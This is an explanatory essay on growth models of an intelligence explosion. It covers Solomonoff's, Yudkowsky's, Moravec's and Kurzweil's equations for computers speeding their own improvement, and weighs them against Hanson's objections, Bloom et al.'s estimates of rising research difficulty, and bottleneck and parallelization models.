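Of all these long records, this one gives computers the largest role. Poets&Quants' *Kellogg's Papanikolaou Breakthrough Innovations Are Alive and Well* (2019) contrasts it with the economist Robert Gordon's view that recent innovation has been merely gradual. Kelly and colleagues consider the current wave comparable to the booms of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. But if progress rose in proportion to computing speed, which has increased many millionfold, the current wave would be far larger than those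 booms. The index also records inventions without showing what helped people make them. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, one of the breakthroughs in the wave of the late 1800s was a mechanical calculator patented in 1888, but this doesn't show that calculators produced the wave. Similarly, the computer patents after 1980 show that computing had become a very productive field for inventors, but only evidence from other fields can show whether computers made inventors there more productive too.

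## Equations in which computers speed up their own improvement

The historical records show no role for computers in the acceleration of the nineteenth century and no clear role in anything since. But the most dramatic forecasts are about a time when computers do the research themselves, which history can't test directly. Several people have written these forecasts as equations in which faster hardware speeds up research, which then produces still faster hardware. In most versions, this loop reaches infinity at a finite date. The mathematics is short and holds up well, so the dispute is about the premises.

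### Solomonoff's growing research community

Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who worked on how machines could learn from data, asked in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) what would happen once a machine could solve problems in computer science about as well as a person. Computing gets cheaper because a few thousand creative scientists and engineers work on it. He reasoned that if machines of equal ability joined them, its price should fall faster.

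His model has two equations:

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

Here *c* is the size of the research community, counting both people and machines, *x* is price-performance, and *R* is the rate of spending on machines. Both *c* and *x* start at 1. The upper equation makes the community grow by however much computing the money buys. The lower one makes price-performance improve at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff assumed that people alone would double it every four years, which sets *A* at (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. Once machines have doubled the community, the doubling time falls to two years. Combining the equations gives

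d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

and the squared term carries *c* to infinity at a finite date for any positive amount of spending.

If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff calculates that growth then becomes infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of the money it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. (The exact solutions are about a tenth of a year shorter.) Cutting the budget by 99 percent therefore delays this point by only about seventeen years.

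Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion that year, but only $100 million by 2025 if prices kept halving every four years. If $10 million a year were spent from then on, his equations would reach infinity around 2036. He didn't take this literally, since an infinity in science usually means that the equations have stopped applying. But he thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years.

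By Nordhaus's figures, computing per dollar rose more than a thousandfold between 1985 and 1995, so the fall in price that Solomonoff expected to take forty years took about ten. Even if his estimate for the brain was ten times too low, which he admitted was possible, the hardware was cheap enough before 2000. No community of machine researchers appeared, because nobody knew how to write the software. Solomonoff had allowed for this, calling a general theory of problem solving the most critical bottleneck and saying it might take one to fifty years.

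The same figures are hard to reconcile with his lower equation. The rate at which computing got cheaper more than tripled from 1975–1985 to 1985–1995 without any artificial researchers, and the model doesn't include whatever caused the increase.

### Doubling times that keep halving

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a researcher at MIRI, was seventeen when he put forward a simpler version on the Extropians mailing list, where futurists debated such questions. Yudkowsky (1996) began with computer power doubling every two years, then changed this to every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. While the researchers are human there is no difference. Once they are programs, each doubling of hardware speed lets them do the same work in half the time. If programs that match human researchers take over the work, the next doubling takes two years, the one after that takes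 one year, then six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Computing power reaches infinity four years after the programs take over.

This argument needs serial speed. Having more programs, or cheaper ones, would not let any of them finish its two years of thinking sooner.

Hanson had suggested that making a mind smarter might get harder so quickly that smarter minds would need longer for each further step. Yudkowsky replied that his recursive Moore's law would outrun any task "no matter *how* it scales up". This assumes what Hanson had questioned, because making hardware faster is also a task that might get harder.

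### Moravec's derivation

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, expressed the same feedback in calculus. He let *W* stand for the world's knowledge and *V* for the speed of computers, without separating serial speed from throughput. His main assumption is that each extra unit of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor:

*V* = e^*W*

Moravec was thinking of innovations that work independently of one another. A better algorithm might need half the computation, a better processor design might get twice the computation from the same number of logic gates, and a better circuit might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together they would make the computer eight times as fast, compared with four times if the improvements added up instead of multiplying.

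Growth depends on who produces the knowledge. If a constant number of people work at a steady pace without help from computers, then d*W*/d*t* = 1. Knowledge grows linearly, *W* = *t*, and speed grows exponentially, *V* = e^*t*, as in an ordinary Moore's law.

If computers produce all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then d*W*/d*t* = *V* = e^*W*. Rearranging gives e^(−*W*) d*W* = d*t*, and integrating both sides gives −e^(−*W*) = *t*, if we set the clock so that the constant is zero. Since e^(−*W*) is the same as 1/*V*,

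*V* = −1/*t*

Time is negative here because it is measured from the singularity. Speed is 1 at *t* = −1, 2 at *t* = −½ and 4 at *t* = −¼. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and speed becomes infinite at *t* = 0.

Moravec thought it most realistic that people would keep working while computers contributed more and more, so that d*W*/d*t* = 1 + *V*. Speed then grows as d*V*/d*t* = *V*(1 + *V*). Integrating this gives ln(*V*/(1 + *V*)) = *t*, and therefore

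*V* = 1/(e^(−*t*) − 1)

While *V* is tiny, people do nearly all the research and the curve follows Moore's law. It still reaches infinity at *t* = 0.

Moravec's unit of time is the time constant of hardware when people do all the research. If speed doubles every two years, this unit is 2/ln 2, or 2.885 years. Computers contribute as much as people when *V* = 1, which happens when e^(−*t*) = 2, at *t* = −0.693. Multiplying 0.693 by 2.885 gives exactly two years, so if people and computers both keep working, speed becomes infinite one ordinary doubling time after computers match human research. If people stop working at that point, it takes 2.9 years.

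Yudkowsky's series takes four years because its programs move to faster machines only after each doubling is complete. In Moravec's version, the programs use every small improvement immediately, so the first doubling takes 1.44 years instead of two, and each later doubling is shortened in the same proportion.

| Who does the research once computers match people | Faster machines arrive only after each full doubling | Every improvement is used at once |
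|---|---|---|
| Computers alone | 4 years to infinity | 2.9 years |
| Computers and people | 2.5 years | 2 years |

The feedback would be almost invisible until shortly before the singularity. With people and computers both working, computers add only 3 percent to the pace of research ten years before the singularity, and 33 percent four years before it. A historical record with no acceleration is therefore compatible with the model. In the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) on the Extropians list, Hanson pointed out that processor speeds had risen enormously over the century while progress had hardly sped up, and Hal Finney replied that computers might still be too small a part of the world's thinking to make a difference. That is a fair answer, but it also means that the steady progress of the past is no evidence for the model, since a plain exponential would look the same.

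### How little feedback is enough

Moravec considered the assumption *V* = e^*W* "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching a growing store of knowledge may take more computation. He tried the weaker assumption *V* = e^√*W*, which still produced a singularity. He then supposed that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, so that total throughput is *V* = *W*². With people still contributing, the solution is *W* = tan *t*, which is infinite at *t* = π/2. Growth became an ordinary exponential only when he weakened the assumption to *V* = *W*.

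The difference comes from how quickly the steps get shorter. If computers do all the research and *V* = *W*, successive units of knowledge take about 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a unit of time, and so on. The total grows without limit, so knowledge is finite at every date. If *V* = *W*², the steps take about 1, ¼, 1/9 and 1/16, and so on. Their total never exceeds 1.65, so knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time.

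Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found the general rule. He took any quantity *x* that drives its own growth according to

d*x*/d*t* = *x*^*a*

and wrote the exponent *a* as (*n* + 1)/*n*. If *x* starts at 1, the solution is *x* = (*n*/(*n* − *t*))^*n*, which is infinite at *t* = *n*. An exponent of 2 gives a singularity at time 1, an exponent of 1.1 at time 10, and an exponent of 1.01 at time 100. Any exponent above 1, however slightly, produces a finite-time singularity. At exactly 1 the growth is exponential, and below 1 the percentage growth rate keeps falling.

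If *x* is hardware speed, an exponent of 2 means that the rate of progress in hardware is proportional to its speed. An exponent of 1.1 means that the rate of progress has an elasticity of only 0.1 with respect to speed. For hardware that starts out doubling every two years, speed becomes infinite after 2.9 years in the proportional case and after 29 years with the elasticity of 0.1. Even very weak feedback is eventually explosive, but it can take a long time. In the weaker case, the rate of progress takes about fourteen years to double. By then hardware is about a thousand times as fast as it was at the start, compared with 150 times under a plain exponential.

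Near the boundary, tiny changes to the equation determine whether *x* becomes infinite at a finite date. The equation d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 + ln *x*) gives a double exponential, which is enormous but finite at every date. If we square the part in brackets, *x* reaches infinity at a finite date. No real data could distinguish the two equations, so we can't learn from evidence whether growth would become literally infinite. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, compares such infinities to those in theories of gravity, where they show the limits of the theory without making it useless elsewhere. He also notes that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. The practical question is how far the rate of progress would rise before something else limited it.

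### Kurzweil's double exponential

Kurzweil gave his own version in an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, titled *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). His *V* is price-performance, and he assumes that it is simply proportional to knowledge, *V* = *c*₁*W*. With computers producing knowledge at a rate proportional to *V*, this leads only to an ordinary exponential. To get something faster, he adds the resources that society devotes to computing, *N*, and assumes that they grow exponentially too:

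d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV*, where *N* = *c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*)

Knowledge and price-performance then grow double-exponentially. The extra acceleration comes entirely from the growing resources, since without them the feedback from computers to knowledge would produce growth at a constant percentage rate.

Sandberg asks why these resources should grow at a fixed rate, independent of *W*. Better technology presumably makes the economy richer, which leaves more to spend on computing. If *N* rises with *W* at all, the exponent goes above 1 and the equations have a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil knew of such equations, but found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a universe with finite matter and energy. He also thought that a double exponential matched the data.

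In his data, computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by the time he wrote. He fitted a curve for *S*, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

*S* = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

This gives one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and about 2.5 billion per second in 2000. Kurzweil put the capacity of the human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. On this curve, that capacity would cost $1,000 in about 2023.

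The curve's most distinctive prediction is that doubling times keep shrinking, and by 2024 they should have been just under eleven months. Epoch AI measured a doubling time of 1.7 years for AI chips between 2023 and 2025, which is nearly twice as long. Spending on those chips was rising steeply at the time, which in Kurzweil's equation should have made them improve faster. Three years of data on one kind of chip is a limited test, but so far the evidence is against the double exponential.

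### Hanson's objections

Two years after the exchange about recursive Moore's law, Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, described Yudkowsky's version as the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. Then he checked its main assumption against history. The argument makes the rate of hardware improvement proportional to the computation that goes into research, and it counts human brains as computers. But Hanson couldn't tell whose brains it was supposed to include. (His message sometimes has "doubling times" where the sense requires rates of improvement.)

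If the equations include all of humanity, hardware should have been improving faster and faster for thousands of years. Instead, it stood still for centuries while the population grew enormously. Nordhaus's later figures for the years before 1945 support the finding that hardware stood still. Population had also tripled since 1930 without a corresponding change in how fast hardware improved.

Perhaps the argument counts only people who design computers. Hanson believed that hardware had not sped up in proportion to their number over the previous half century, though he had no figures and asked the list for some. Nordhaus's series supplies the hardware half of those figures. Price-performance improved twice as fast in the decade after 1945, when a few small teams were building computers, as it did between 1975 and 1985, when a large industry was. Hanson also argued that putting lots of people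 to work on computers in 1700 would hardly have helped, and that doubling the number of computer researchers the following year would not halve the doubling time.

These objections most weaken Solomonoff's model, which assumes that doubling the research community doubles the rate of progress. They also weaken Moravec's assumption that each unit of knowledge multiplies hardware speed. Science advanced immensely between 1700 and 1940, but calculation barely got cheaper, so *V* = e^*W* describes, at best, one kind of knowledge in one period.

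Damien Sullivan, who also posted to the list, disputed Yudkowsky's premise that Moore's law was the achievement of "constant, unenhanced minds". Engineers were already using each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and Sullivan doubted that they could have built the chips of 1998 without the previous ones, or at least not in two years. The objection is serious, because better tools and a growing number of engineers should have made hardware improve faster and faster. It didn't do so consistently, which suggests that something was holding it back. The obvious candidate is that each improvement was harder to find than the last.

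Yudkowsky (1998) replied the same day that the passage was meant to illustrate positive feedback, not to make a technical argument. He said recursive Moore's law was not plausible as an actual scenario, because there was no reason to extend the doubling time forever or to assume that programs would have exactly human abilities. He thought the scenario understated the case, since it ignored minds that were smarter, not just faster. Hanson answered that the passage was still by far the most technical argument about timing on Yudkowsky's web pages.

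### Yudkowsky's later answer

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in 2008 with the essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, which claims that the feedback from faster computers is weak when engineers *use* them and strong when engineers *run on* them. He guessed that if the chip maker Intel had to work with ten-year-old computers, an eighteen-month doubling time would stretch to about nineteen months, and that with computers from ten years in the future, it might shrink to seventeen. When a commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on ten-year-old machines, Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many of them together. Neither had measurements. But if the engineers were programs, moving them to chips six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast, provided that their robots and instruments sped up as well.

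That distinction makes it easier to answer Hanson, because it is consistent with faster tools having had little effect in the past. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) also answers the objection about the number of researchers. Discoveries depend on earlier discoveries, so having more researchers is not like having faster ones. Nobody could have invented the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. A crowd of computer scientists in 1700 would have been stuck, but people who thought a thousand times faster might have covered the next 245 years of discoveries in three months, if their experiments could keep up. Yudkowsky goes further than Hanson in thinking that human science gains remarkably little from adding people.

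This answers the objection about numbers, but it greatly narrows the claim. On this view, progress depends only on how quickly each researcher can think, not on the total amount of computation. As Yudkowsky acknowledges, serial speed has grown little since 2004. Extra processors mean more artificial researchers, and he has just argued that more researchers don't help much. There are two possible replies. A program that works like a brain could spread its thinking over many processors, so more throughput might speed up a single mind. Programs could also cooperate better than people do, because they could copy knowledge directly instead of explaining it in words. Solomonoff argued similarly in 1985 that a machine with *n* times the capacity should be much more than *n* times as productive. Both replies are reasonable, but Solomonoff and Yudkowsky were guessing about machines that didn't yet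 exist.

The 2013 paper also challenges the idea that hardware gets harder to improve. Yudkowsky argues that the pace of Moore's law must depend on the engineers rather than on calendar time. A mind running a million times as fast as a human one would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be strange if a company of such minds still needed eighteen months for each new generation of chips. This is a convincing argument that faster researchers would speed up hardware progress, but it doesn't establish that the speed-up would be proportional or that it would continue.

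He also argued that a smooth rise in difficulty steep enough to prevent an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers could never have kept up exponential progress. This would follow if human effort had stayed constant, but Yudkowsky notes that Intel kept investing exponentially more money and researcher-hours, and this growing effort could have hidden growing difficulty. However, he points out that computing power doubled faster than the investment did. Programs that sped up along with the chips would therefore gain research capacity faster than Intel had, so an explosion remains possible even if the work gets harder.

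Factories and experiments are another obstacle. Yudkowsky accepts that instruments mostly limit the pace of astronomy and particle physics, but he thinks researchers limit the pace of most other fields, because their laboratories close at night. Chip making probably falls in between. If each two-year doubling includes six months of building and testing that faster thinking can't shorten, the doublings take 2 years, 1.25 years, 0.875 years and so on, approaching six months. Hardware improvement then approaches four times today's speed, and there is no singularity. Fast-thinking programs would have good reason to build faster factories, but they would have to keep doing so at an ever-increasing pace to produce a singularity.

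By 2013, Yudkowsky no longer expected Moore's law to matter much. He thought a program would improve itself sooner by finding better algorithms or spreading onto existing computers than by waiting for new chips. He still expected an explosion of machine intelligence, but not because of the argument he had made at seventeen.

### The assumption behind the infinity

Moravec's *W* looks like a measure of knowledge, but since *V* = e^*W*, it is only the logarithm of hardware speed under another name. If we remove it, the equation for research by computers alone becomes

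(d*V*/d*t*)/*V* = *V*

which is proportional tracking applied to hardware. Yudkowsky's series makes the same assumption in steps, and Solomonoff's lower equation makes it for a community of people and machines. Everything after that is algebra.

One of the two claims in this assumption is that twice the computation produces twice the research. Commenting on equations like Moravec's, Hanson (1999) pointed out that economists normally expect diminishing returns from increasing any single input, but possibly increasing returns from increasing all of them together. He wrote growth as a product of inputs, each raised to a power below 1. For example, computing might have an exponent of 0.4, laboratory equipment 0.4 and human labour 0.3. If only computing and equipment can grow along with output, the exponents total 0.8 and percentage growth slows. If machines can replace the human labour too, the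 total is 1.1, which by Moravec's rule is enough for a singularity. Faster computers would therefore not be enough unless they could also replace whatever inputs were still scarce.

The other claim is that each doubling of speed takes no more research than the last. If each takes 50 percent more, the total time to infinite speed in Yudkowsky's series rises from four years to eight. If each takes twice as much, the extra work cancels out the extra speed, and machines that do all their own research still need two years for every doubling. If each takes more than twice as much, progress slows down.

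Kurzweil once suggested to Yudkowsky, in an offhand reply, that the difficulty of improving chips might rise at the same rate as the intelligence working on it. Yudkowsky asked why the two should match. There is no reason to expect an exact match, but any rise in difficulty that at least doubles the research needed for each successive doubling would prevent the singularity. None of these authors measured whether difficulty rises that fast.

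## Growth models in which ideas get harder to find

A feedback loop from faster computers to faster research can run away only if improvements don't become harder to find too quickly. Economists have a standard equation for this, which goes back to a model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *R*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

*A* is the level of a technology, which could be the density of a chip or the productivity of a whole country, and *R* is research input. The exponent λ describes how much a larger research effort helps at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology advances. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the rate of progress:

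*g* = *R*^λ/*A*^β

If β is zero, a fixed group of researchers improves the technology by the same percentage every year, but if β is positive, that percentage falls as the technology gets better.

Suppose that 1,000 researchers improve a battery by 10 percent a year, and that λ and β are both 1. Once the battery is twice as good, the same 1,000 people improve it by only 5 percent a year. Restoring the 10 percent rate takes 2,000 researchers, and after the next doubling it takes 4,000. At 10 percent a year the battery doubles in quality about every seven years, so the workforce has to double about that often. With a β of 0.5 and λ still at 1, about 1,400 researchers would be enough after the first doubling. With β at 1 and λ at 0.5, the first doubling would require 4,000 researchers to keep the same rate, because extra people help less.

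In general, progress stays steady only if *R*^λ grows as fast as *A*^β, which means that

*g* = λ*g*_R/β

where *g*_R is the growth rate of research input.

If computers supply the research input for some other technology, this equation implies proportional tracking at any given moment and logarithmic tracking in the long run. If λ is 1, a one-time thousandfold speed-up would make progress a thousand times faster at first, but each advance would make the next one harder, and the rate would fall back. The technology would end up a thousand times better than it would otherwise have been if β is 1, but less than eight times better if β is 3.4.

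### How much harder chips, crops and diseases became to work on

The best-known measurements of β come from the working paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). It measures the output of research as the percentage growth of a technology. It usually measures the input as research and development spending divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Research productivity is the output divided by the input, and it would stay constant if β were zero.

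"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures the research effort behind Moore's law by adding up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. It uses patents to estimate how much of the research at conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung was about semiconductors. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density kept doubling about every two years, while research effort rose eighteenfold. If the rate of progress had risen in proportion to research effort, density would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014.

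Other ways of counting the research give increases of eightfold to 26-fold. Counting only Intel gives 347-fold, but Intel did 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so this figure mainly shows how far off the result would be without the early firms. The eighteenfold figure also appears in the abstract of the version published in the *American Economic Review* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020).

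| What improved | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, counting seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Corn yields, counting crop protection too | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold | 4.5 |
| Wheat yields, counting seed research only | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.8 |
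| Cotton yields, counting crop protection too | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | None (it rose by two thirds) | −0.9 |
| US total factor productivity | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |

In medicine, the results depend heavily on what one counts. Each new drug that US regulators approved took about five times as much research in 2014 as in 1970. Bloom and colleagues also compared the years of life saved from particular diseases with the number of scientific publications about those diseases. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one. But research productivity had been rising until the mid-1980s. If we count all publications on cancer instead of only trials, research productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2 between 1975 and 2006.

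Across the US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate. The blog Nintil cites a 2020 follow-up that used the same method outside the United States, with similar results.

Chips have a low β, even though research productivity fell faster there than in the whole economy, because β compares the rise in difficulty with the progress made. Chip density doubled more than twenty times in those 43 years, and each doubling took only about 15 percent more research than the one before. At a β of 3.4, each doubling of national productivity takes about ten times as much research as the one before. Research productivity fell so far in chips because companies spent enough to get through so many doublings.

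### Objections to the measurements

Some critics think that ideas aren't getting harder to find as long as the same effort keeps producing the same absolute gain. An OECD publication illustrates this with US corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 to 150. The research equation gives constant absolute gains for constant effort when β is exactly 1, so these critics object to the phrase "harder to find" and not to the equation. Bloom and colleagues admit that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

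The corn example raises doubts about the size of their estimates. They put β for corn at 4.5 or 7.2 because they count a large increase in research aimed at corn yields, whereas constant research would imply a β of 1. The periods differ somewhat, but most of the gap seems to come from which research they count as relevant. I trust the finding that β is positive for most crops much more than any particular value.

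Total factor productivity is a more doubtful measure of ideas. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, argue that nobody should use it to measure innovation. Bloom and colleagues themselves note that it can rise without new inventions when workers and capital move to better firms. This makes the figure for the whole economy less reliable, but not the one for chips, where output is a count of transistors.

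Research productivity has fallen across the economy as a whole, so new fields have not made up for declines in older ones. It has also fallen for individual products, including chips and most crops, so total research has not grown only because there are more products to improve. Among the publicly traded US firms that Bloom and colleagues examined, research productivity fell in more than 85 percent. Some of the decline may have causes other than ideas getting harder to find, such as firms doing research mainly to protect their market position.

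The most important problem for the question of computing speed is that the method divides all research spending by wages, including what laboratories spent on computers. A dollar bought vastly more computing in 2014 than in 1971, so the method understates the growth of research input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* avoids this by averaging the growth rates of the inputs, weighted by their shares of spending. If computing made up a tenth of chip research spending, for example, and became 35 percent a year cheaper relative to wages, research input would have grown by about 10 percent a year instead of 7. That would raise β for chips from 0.2 to about 0.3.

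### When computers do all the research

Now suppose that computers replace the researchers completely and that the number of computers stays fixed. If the technology they are improving is their own hardware, research input grows in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* in the research equation gives

*g* ∝ *A*^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, every improvement raises the rate of progress, which reaches infinity at a finite date by the rule behind Moravec's equations. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, progress slows down.

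With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, chips easily meet the condition for an explosion, despite the eighteenfold rise in research effort. Each doubling of performance doubles the research capacity, while the next doubling takes only 15 percent more research. If the first doubling takes two years, the next ones take 1.15 years, 0.66 years and so on, for a total of 4.7 years. Yudkowsky's series, in which difficulty doesn't rise at all, adds up to four years. A β of 0.3 wouldn't change the conclusion.

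Uncertainty about λ has a limited effect on this result. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the two kinds of diminishing returns are hard to tell apart in data on the whole economy. But while growth is steady, the ratio λ/β equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research. For chips, this ratio is about 5 whatever λ is. If λ were only 0.5, β would be 0.1. Progress would still accelerate, but the doublings would take about eight years in total instead of 4.7.

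For the whole economy the ratio is about 0.3. If research input rose only in proportion to productivity, growth would slow. Progress could still be very fast if research input grew for some other reason. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar ratio but assumes that AI research effort grows extremely quickly for a decade. It calculates that productivity would rise about fiftyfold, as much as it would in 300 years at the ordinary pace. Growth in AI research effort drives the progress in this calculation, so the pace would fall back once that effort stopped growing.

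The argument for chips relies on the extreme assumption that computers replace everything that goes into research, including the work of running laboratories and building prototypes. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, is more cautious about the general case, writing in a review of growth theory only that growth could speed up if machines can replace people in producing ideas.

Partial replacement changes the condition. The simplest way to represent it is to multiply the two inputs,

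*R* = *L*^(1−*s*) · *C*^*s*

where *L* is human labour, *C* is compute and *s* is the elasticity of research input with respect to compute. Growth now accelerates only if λ*s* is greater than β, so for chips *s* has to exceed 0.2. Suppose it is 0.1. Doubling the performance of chips then raises research input by 7 percent, which isn't enough to offset the 15 percent rise in difficulty, and steady progress still requires more people. If their number grows by 2 percent a year, chips improve by 18 percent a year, compared with 10 percent if computers didn't help at all. The feedback makes progress faster, but it doesn't make it accelerate.

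Even this formula overstates how well computers can replace researchers. With *s* at 0.5, it implies that one researcher with a million computers gets as much done as a thousand researchers with a thousand computers, which is implausible if some of the work needs a person.

### Tasks that computers can't do

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) asked what a technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow explosively. Investors fund the best projects first and stop at the one that just meets the return they demand. This return depends mostly on human impatience, and Hanson puts it at about 3 percent a year plus the growth rate of people's consumption. If a technology makes only some projects much more profitable, competitors rush to start them earlier, and their competition uses up the extra profit. For growth to become very fast, the technology has to greatly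 raise the return on the *worst* project that anyone funds, which means improving almost every form of capital.

Bottlenecks make it hard for the economy to speed up as fast as computers do. Even if generating electricity cost nothing, bills wouldn't fall much, because most of the price covers delivery. Cheap hardware has a similarly limited effect, because businesses also need people who understand both computers and the business, and training them doesn't get cheaper nearly as fast. Hanson suspected that people expected the economy to match the pace of computers because they thought of it as mostly computation. He replied that as computing sped up, other physical processes would limit the economy's speed.

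Hanson did think that many technologies together might eventually produce fast growth, perhaps around 2150. He extrapolated this date from four points between 1750 and 1995, and he called the earliest growth estimate very crude. His condition for a single technology is more useful than the date. A machine that could do any human job would be the best candidate to meet it, since almost every project needs labour, but a machine good only at calculation would not.

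Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) brought the same concern into growth theory in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They start from the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming and later manufacturing, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones expand. Growth then depends less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites later work by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, who found that uneven innovation across industries has slowed US productivity growth.

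The same thing can happen within research as computing gets cheaper. Aghion, Jones and Jones conclude that even when AI automates much of the production of ideas, the tasks it hasn't automated can prevent explosive growth.

### Unlimited compute with a ceiling on research

Economists often describe such bottlenecks with the *constant-elasticity production function*:

*R* = (*aC*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

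Here *a* is the weight of the tasks that computers do. The number ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can take the place of the other. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is exactly 1, the function becomes the product formula.

Take a laboratory in which computers and people each have a weight of one half, and let ρ be −1, so that σ is 0.5. The formula becomes

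*R* = 1/(0.5/*C* + 0.5/*L*)

If *C* and *L* both start at 1, so does research input. Multiplying compute by 10 raises it to 1.82, and multiplying compute by 100 raises it to 1.98. With unlimited compute, the first term disappears and research input reaches 2, its limit without more people. The same formula describes the clerk with the adding machine, with *a* at one third and a limit of 1.5.

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ, as the table shows for a laboratory that starts with equal weights and keeps the number of people fixed.

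| Elasticity of substitution | Research input with 1,000 times the compute | Research input with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 266 | No ceiling |

Elasticities of 0.9 and 1 look fairly similar even after a thousandfold increase in compute, but an elasticity of 0.9 eventually stops an explosion, while an elasticity of 1 may not. Economists have tried to estimate this elasticity, σ, for AI laboratories, but if the true value is near 1, only very precise estimates would settle the question.

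Once research input reaches its ceiling, progress continues but slows, because input stays constant while ideas keep getting harder to find. For chips, the rate of progress would fall by about 13 percent with each doubling of performance.

The ceiling can rise, however, if computers learn to do more tasks. In the laboratory with σ at 0.5, cutting the weight of human-only tasks from a half to a tenth raises the ceiling from 2 to 10. If the weight halved every ten years, the ceiling would double every ten years, or grow by 7 percent a year. Research effort on chips grew at about that rate between 1971 and 2014, so such growth would be enough to maintain Moore's law but not to accelerate it.

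*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two kinds of AI progress. More efficient AI lets a laboratory run more automated researchers on the same hardware, while more capable AI can take over tasks that only people could do before. In the model, sustained acceleration needs both. If only efficiency improves fast enough, human-only tasks become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, which can't sustain exponential growth when ideas get harder to find.

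In other recent models, the bottlenecks look easier to overcome. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models many research fields that help one another and an economy that spends part of its extra output on more research. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent of tasks in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads quickly enough, but the speed of that spread is the hardest thing in the model to predict. The outcome could differ between drug design and software, so Benjamin Jones proposes in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* to measure the share of tasks AI performs in each field, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks.

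### Research steps that must follow one another

Even if computers can do every research task, adding more of them may not speed up research indefinitely. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starts by contrasting research with production. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods by repeating what it already does, but two research teams that do the same work find only one idea.

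The usual research equation accounts for duplicated work by setting λ below 1, but enough researchers can still produce any speed of progress. With λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast, so an improvement that used to take two years would take less than a day. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory that builds robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to identify an improvement, install it and test it before the next round can start.

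He therefore adds a ceiling on how much research input people or machines can use at once. The ceiling depends on *parallelization technology*, meaning anything that helps them divide up the work and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would raise the ceiling, because engineers could test many changes at the same time. Software that coordinates a team of AI agents raises the ceiling for AI research.

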